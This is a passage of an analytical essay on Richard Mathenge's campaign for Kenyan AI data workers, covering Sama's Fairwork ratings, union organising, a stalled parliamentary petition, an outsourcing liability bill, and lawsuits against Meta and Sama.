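The 2024 list is milder than the previous year's petition. The petitioners wanted exploitative companies to lose their licences and the law to treat harmful content as a workplace hazard, and the list includes neither demand. It also doesn't cover what a client owes workers when it ends a contract, although the sudden end of the OpenAI work was one of the petitioners' grievances. The request for "performance-based incentives" is a little odd from a former team leader at Sama, where agents could already earn commission for speed and workers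 said pressure to produce kept them from counselling.

### Techworker Community Africa and other work

Mathenge also co-founded Techworker Community Africa, which describes itself as both an NGO and "a for-profit data agency". The NGO offers civic education, psychological support and training. The agency supplies clients with data workers, project managers and content moderators, and promises to do so "quickly and affordably".

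That puts it in much the same business as Sama. An agency run by former data workers might well treat workers better, and it could show clients that decent terms are affordable. But its founders now have a commercial reason to keep labour cheap, and its website lists no pay rates. The organisation claims to be more than 4,000 strong, but it also offers clients teams of up to "4000+" workers, so the figure may count people available for hire, not active members.

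Sundance Collab's biography of Mathenge says he is also "a global AI policy maker working with Partnership on AI", a non-profit that brings companies, researchers and campaign groups together to write guidelines on AI. "Policy maker" is a generous description, since companies can ignore the guidelines and the biography doesn't say which ones he has worked on.

More recently he and Okinyi took part in *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch. Veatch then led a Sundance Collab session about the film with both men, as well as Krystal Kauffman and Milagros Miceli, who had worked with Mathenge on his own film. A fairly small group of people has therefore brought his account from a research project to film-makers.

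### The argument and the replies to it

Mathenge argues that AI depends on data workers: "without us, there is no AI". He says they do the work while the profits "end up in the Global North", the world's richer countries, and that they are "used and dumped, and their lives are left worse off". He wants the companies to pay them fairly, look after their well-being and treat them with dignity.

He wants the companies to keep providing the work, but under better conditions. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, he calls bringing in investors to deal with youth unemployment "a good thing", provided that people have a suitable environment to work in. With both in place, he says, the workers would "have no reason to fight". He is also proud of having helped make ChatGPT safer, and thinks the people who did that work deserved better terms.

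"Without us, there is no AI" is too strong if he means it literally. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on text that nobody had labelled, and companies now use language models to do some of the labelling. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that commissions harmful work owes fair pay and care to the people who do it, even if it could have managed without them. Workers lose bargaining power as the need for labellers falls, so laws and common standards matter more to Mathenge's programme than anything a union could win by withholding labour.

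The claim that workers end up worse off also needs qualifying, because the randomised trial of Sama's training and jobs found a large rise in average earnings. But the trial measured income across the company's ordinary work, while Mathenge is talking mainly about the mental health of people who read abusive text, who could earn more and still be badly harmed.

Companies usually reply that the contractor is responsible. OpenAI said this in January 2023, although it had chosen the task and agreed the fee that had to cover everything else. Sama's closure further weakens this reply, because workers may recover little from an employer that is winding up. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that studies technology companies in Africa, argues that outsourcing leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor while another company benefits from their labour, as Ngugi (2026) reports in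 *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

Mathenge is asking for a living wage, which depends on the price of food and rent in Nairobi, not on what other outsourcing companies pay. Defenders of Sama's pay say it was good for the region, and Sama does seem to have paid more than many of its rivals. Sama says it also pays a living wage, but Fairwork (2025) checked Sama's calculation and found that it left workers' dependants out of the cost of food, usually the largest expense in a poor household.

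The danger to jobs is harder to dismiss, because a client can move labelling to another country far more easily than it can move a factory. Some of Mathenge's colleagues lost their jobs when the OpenAI work ended. When Meta pulled out in April 2026, Sama tried to keep the work and failed, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Opponents of the lawsuits against Meta told TIME in December 2024 that a ruling for the workers would make Kenya less attractive to foreign firms, and Sama has since blamed litigation for its closure.

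Industry-wide standards would help with this, since a client would save less by moving if contractors everywhere had to offer similar terms. Kenya can't impose such standards alone. Until they exist, long notice periods or client-funded severance pay would protect people when a contract ends. The 2024 list is weaker for including neither.

### Pay and conditions at Sama

The best evidence on whether Sama's conditions improved comes from Fairwork's two assessments. Fairwork scores a company on five principles and awards up to two points for each, the second only if the company has earned the first. Its researchers study public documents, question managers and interview workers, and outside reviewers then score the evidence independently. A missing point means that Fairwork couldn't confirm compliance, not necessarily that it found a violation.

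Sama first scored zero out of ten. It then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, and ended 2023 with five points. Two years later its score had fallen to three.

| Principle (two points each) | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **5** | **3** |

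The fall from five to three doesn't show that conditions got worse, because the two assessments used different methods. In 2023 Fairwork gave points for promises, and in 2025 it gave them only for policies and practices already in place. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments. Sama had arranged most of the first interviews, but for the follow-up it refused access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead found 32 workers through unions, worker organisations, its own contacts and social media. Recruiting them this way protected them from their managers' influence but may have attracted people with complaints. GPAI's *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (2023), the report on the first assessment, includes thanks to a Sama "lead collaborator" for his support, so Sama cooperated more closely with that assessment.

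Sama made some progress on Mathenge's main demand, a living wage. In August 2025 it raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by only 2%, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238), but the new minimum was 47% above the basic salary of an agent on the OpenAI project, before adjusting for inflation. Fairwork still judged it too low for a worker with dependants. Workers described living "hand to mouth", and some relied on loans.

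Sama also agreed to count meetings, wellness sessions and the correction of rejected tasks as paid time. Workers had told Fairwork that they weren't paid for this time, although Sama had promised in 2023 to eliminate unpaid overtime. Sama's policy on workplace illness now covers mental health conditions caused by work, which would have mattered to Mathenge's team. But Sama had stopped doing content moderation and language work before the first assessment, so neither score measures how well it would protect someone who reads descriptions of child abuse all day.

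Job security remained poor. Sama now matched contracts to the length of a project, but it had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts standard, and nobody had a permanent contract. One man had worked there since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts. Workers still went unpaid between projects and received no severance if Sama did not renew their contracts. Sama gave all its staff courses on harassment, safety and grievances, which are useful, but Mathenge was asking for training that would lead to better jobs.

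Fairwork attributes these changes to its own dealings with Sama, which had invited Fairwork's researchers in before the union existed. There is no evidence that Mathenge's interviews and the petition made the company keener to get a decent score, though they may have. The reforms also matter less now that Sama has closed, since they were one company's policies and other employers don't have to adopt them. Fairwork has started a certification scheme that encourages clients to write labour standards into their contracts with suppliers. This is close to what Mathenge wants from the industry, except that joining is voluntary.

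### The union after 2023

The African Content Moderators Union had around 400 members by October 2023, according to organisers quoted in Sowetan's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights* (2023). That was more than double the number who had voted to create it in May. Mathenge said most were from Kenya. Organisers also told The Japan Times (2023) that some members feared losing their jobs if their membership became known, which would make it hard to recruit openly or check the figure.

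Mathenge can claim part of the credit for this growth as one of the union's founders and organisers, but turning members into bargaining power has been harder. The union was still waiting for registration in September 2024, and there is no confirmation that it has since been registered. Sama said in 2023, in Context's *Mental trauma*, that it supported its employees' right to unionise. It later adopted a policy on freedom of association, but by October 2025 it had neither recognised an independent workers' body nor taken steps towards a collective agreement. One worker told Fairwork that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice". Another said that managers answered complaints about pay or hours by saying workers could quit.

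Kenyan data workers have formed several other groups. The Data Labelers Association, whose president is Joan Kinyua, is separate from Mathenge's union and organises people who do the kind of work he did. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* covered a joint press conference in August 2025, where Kinyua and Naftali Wambalo, a content moderators' representative, opposed a bill on outsourcing. Mathenge had argued in 2023 that labellers belonged in the same movement as moderators. The two now cooperate, although labellers also have their own organisation, and there is no evidence that he brought this about.

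A court ruling in June 2026 may help all of them. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it gave outsourced workers the right to join trade unions and to benefit from collective agreements at their workplaces. Kenya's main trade union federation welcomed it. But the right to benefit from a collective agreement is of little use where none exists, and Sama's workers had none.

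### Parliament and the law

More than three years after Mathenge and his colleagues petitioned the National Assembly, the petition has no confirmed outcome. A committee normally examines a petition and sends its report to the petitioners. A list from the National Assembly of Kenya (2026) shows that it received one unrelated petition in November 2022, set a deadline of April 2023 for the report and produced it that August. At that pace, the ChatGPT petitioners would have received a report by spring 2024. Mwananchi's *How cases against technology giants could shape digital jobs in Kenya*, an undated article apparently from that year, describes the petition as still before the Assembly.

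OpenAI responded to the petition with a public statement about its wellness standards for annotators. The statement is the clearest direct result of Mathenge's campaign, but it did not commit the company to anything new.

The main attempt to change the law since then, a 2024 bill to amend Kenya's business laws, has alarmed the workers. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a town hall meeting in Nairobi that Sama's court cases had "really bothered" him and promised outsourcing companies that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama had taken its problem to the president. Ruto said the law had already changed, but it hadn't. The Senate gave the bill its first reading in March 2025 and its third that August, according to Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker, *The Business Laws (Amendment)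 Bill, 2024*.

Clause 10 would change the definitions of employer and employee in the Employment Act. allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* reported in July 2026 that Kimani Ichung'wah, majority leader in the National Assembly, defended it as a way to recognise remote workers in outsourcing. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the bill as a response to growing scrutiny of working conditions. But tech workers who challenged it in court said it would make the outsourcing company solely liable, even where the client provided the tools and managed the work, according to Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*.

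These descriptions are compatible. If the law names the outsourcing company as the employer, a worker has an obvious party to sue, and the client has a good reason to ask a judge to remove it from the case. The 2023 petitioners asked parliament to amend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers. This bill would amend the Act, but it could also make OpenAI's argument about who is responsible part of Kenyan law.

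The challenge failed in June 2026, when the judge ruled that it was premature because the National Assembly could still change or reject the bill (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). He did not decide whether clause 10 was lawful. The following month, labour leaders asked the government to amend clauses 10, 11 and 12, which were then before the Assembly, according to Kipruto (2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). The president had not signed the bill by August 2026.

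Mathenge's petition probably had little to do with any of this. Ruto was reacting to the lawsuits, and TechCabal traces the bill to a September 2024 court ruling.

### The cases against Meta and Sama

That ruling came from Kenya's Court of Appeal, which rejected Meta's attempts to keep both Daniel Motaung's case and the Facebook moderators' dismissal case out of the country's courts. The dismissal case is also against Sama and Majorel, the contractor that replaced Sama. Mediation in that case had failed by October 2023 (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

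The Court of Appeal decided only that Kenyan courts could hear the claims, and the claimants still have to prove them. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings in both cases. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says this delayed the dismissal case on its way to trial. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million.

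Even a favourable order may not help workers quickly. Early in the dismissal case, a judge told the companies to keep paying the moderators until the court reached a decision. A speaker on the 2023 Tech Policy Press podcast in which Mathenge took part said that Sama and Meta had disobeyed the order.

Mathenge is probably not a party to any of these cases. Motaung brought his own case, and a ruling published by Kenya Law (2023) describes the dismissal case as a dispute over redundancy notices to Facebook moderators. Mathenge's team labelled text for OpenAI, which is not a defendant. A win against Meta could make it easier for workers like Mathenge's team to sue a foreign client, but any damages would go to the moderators.
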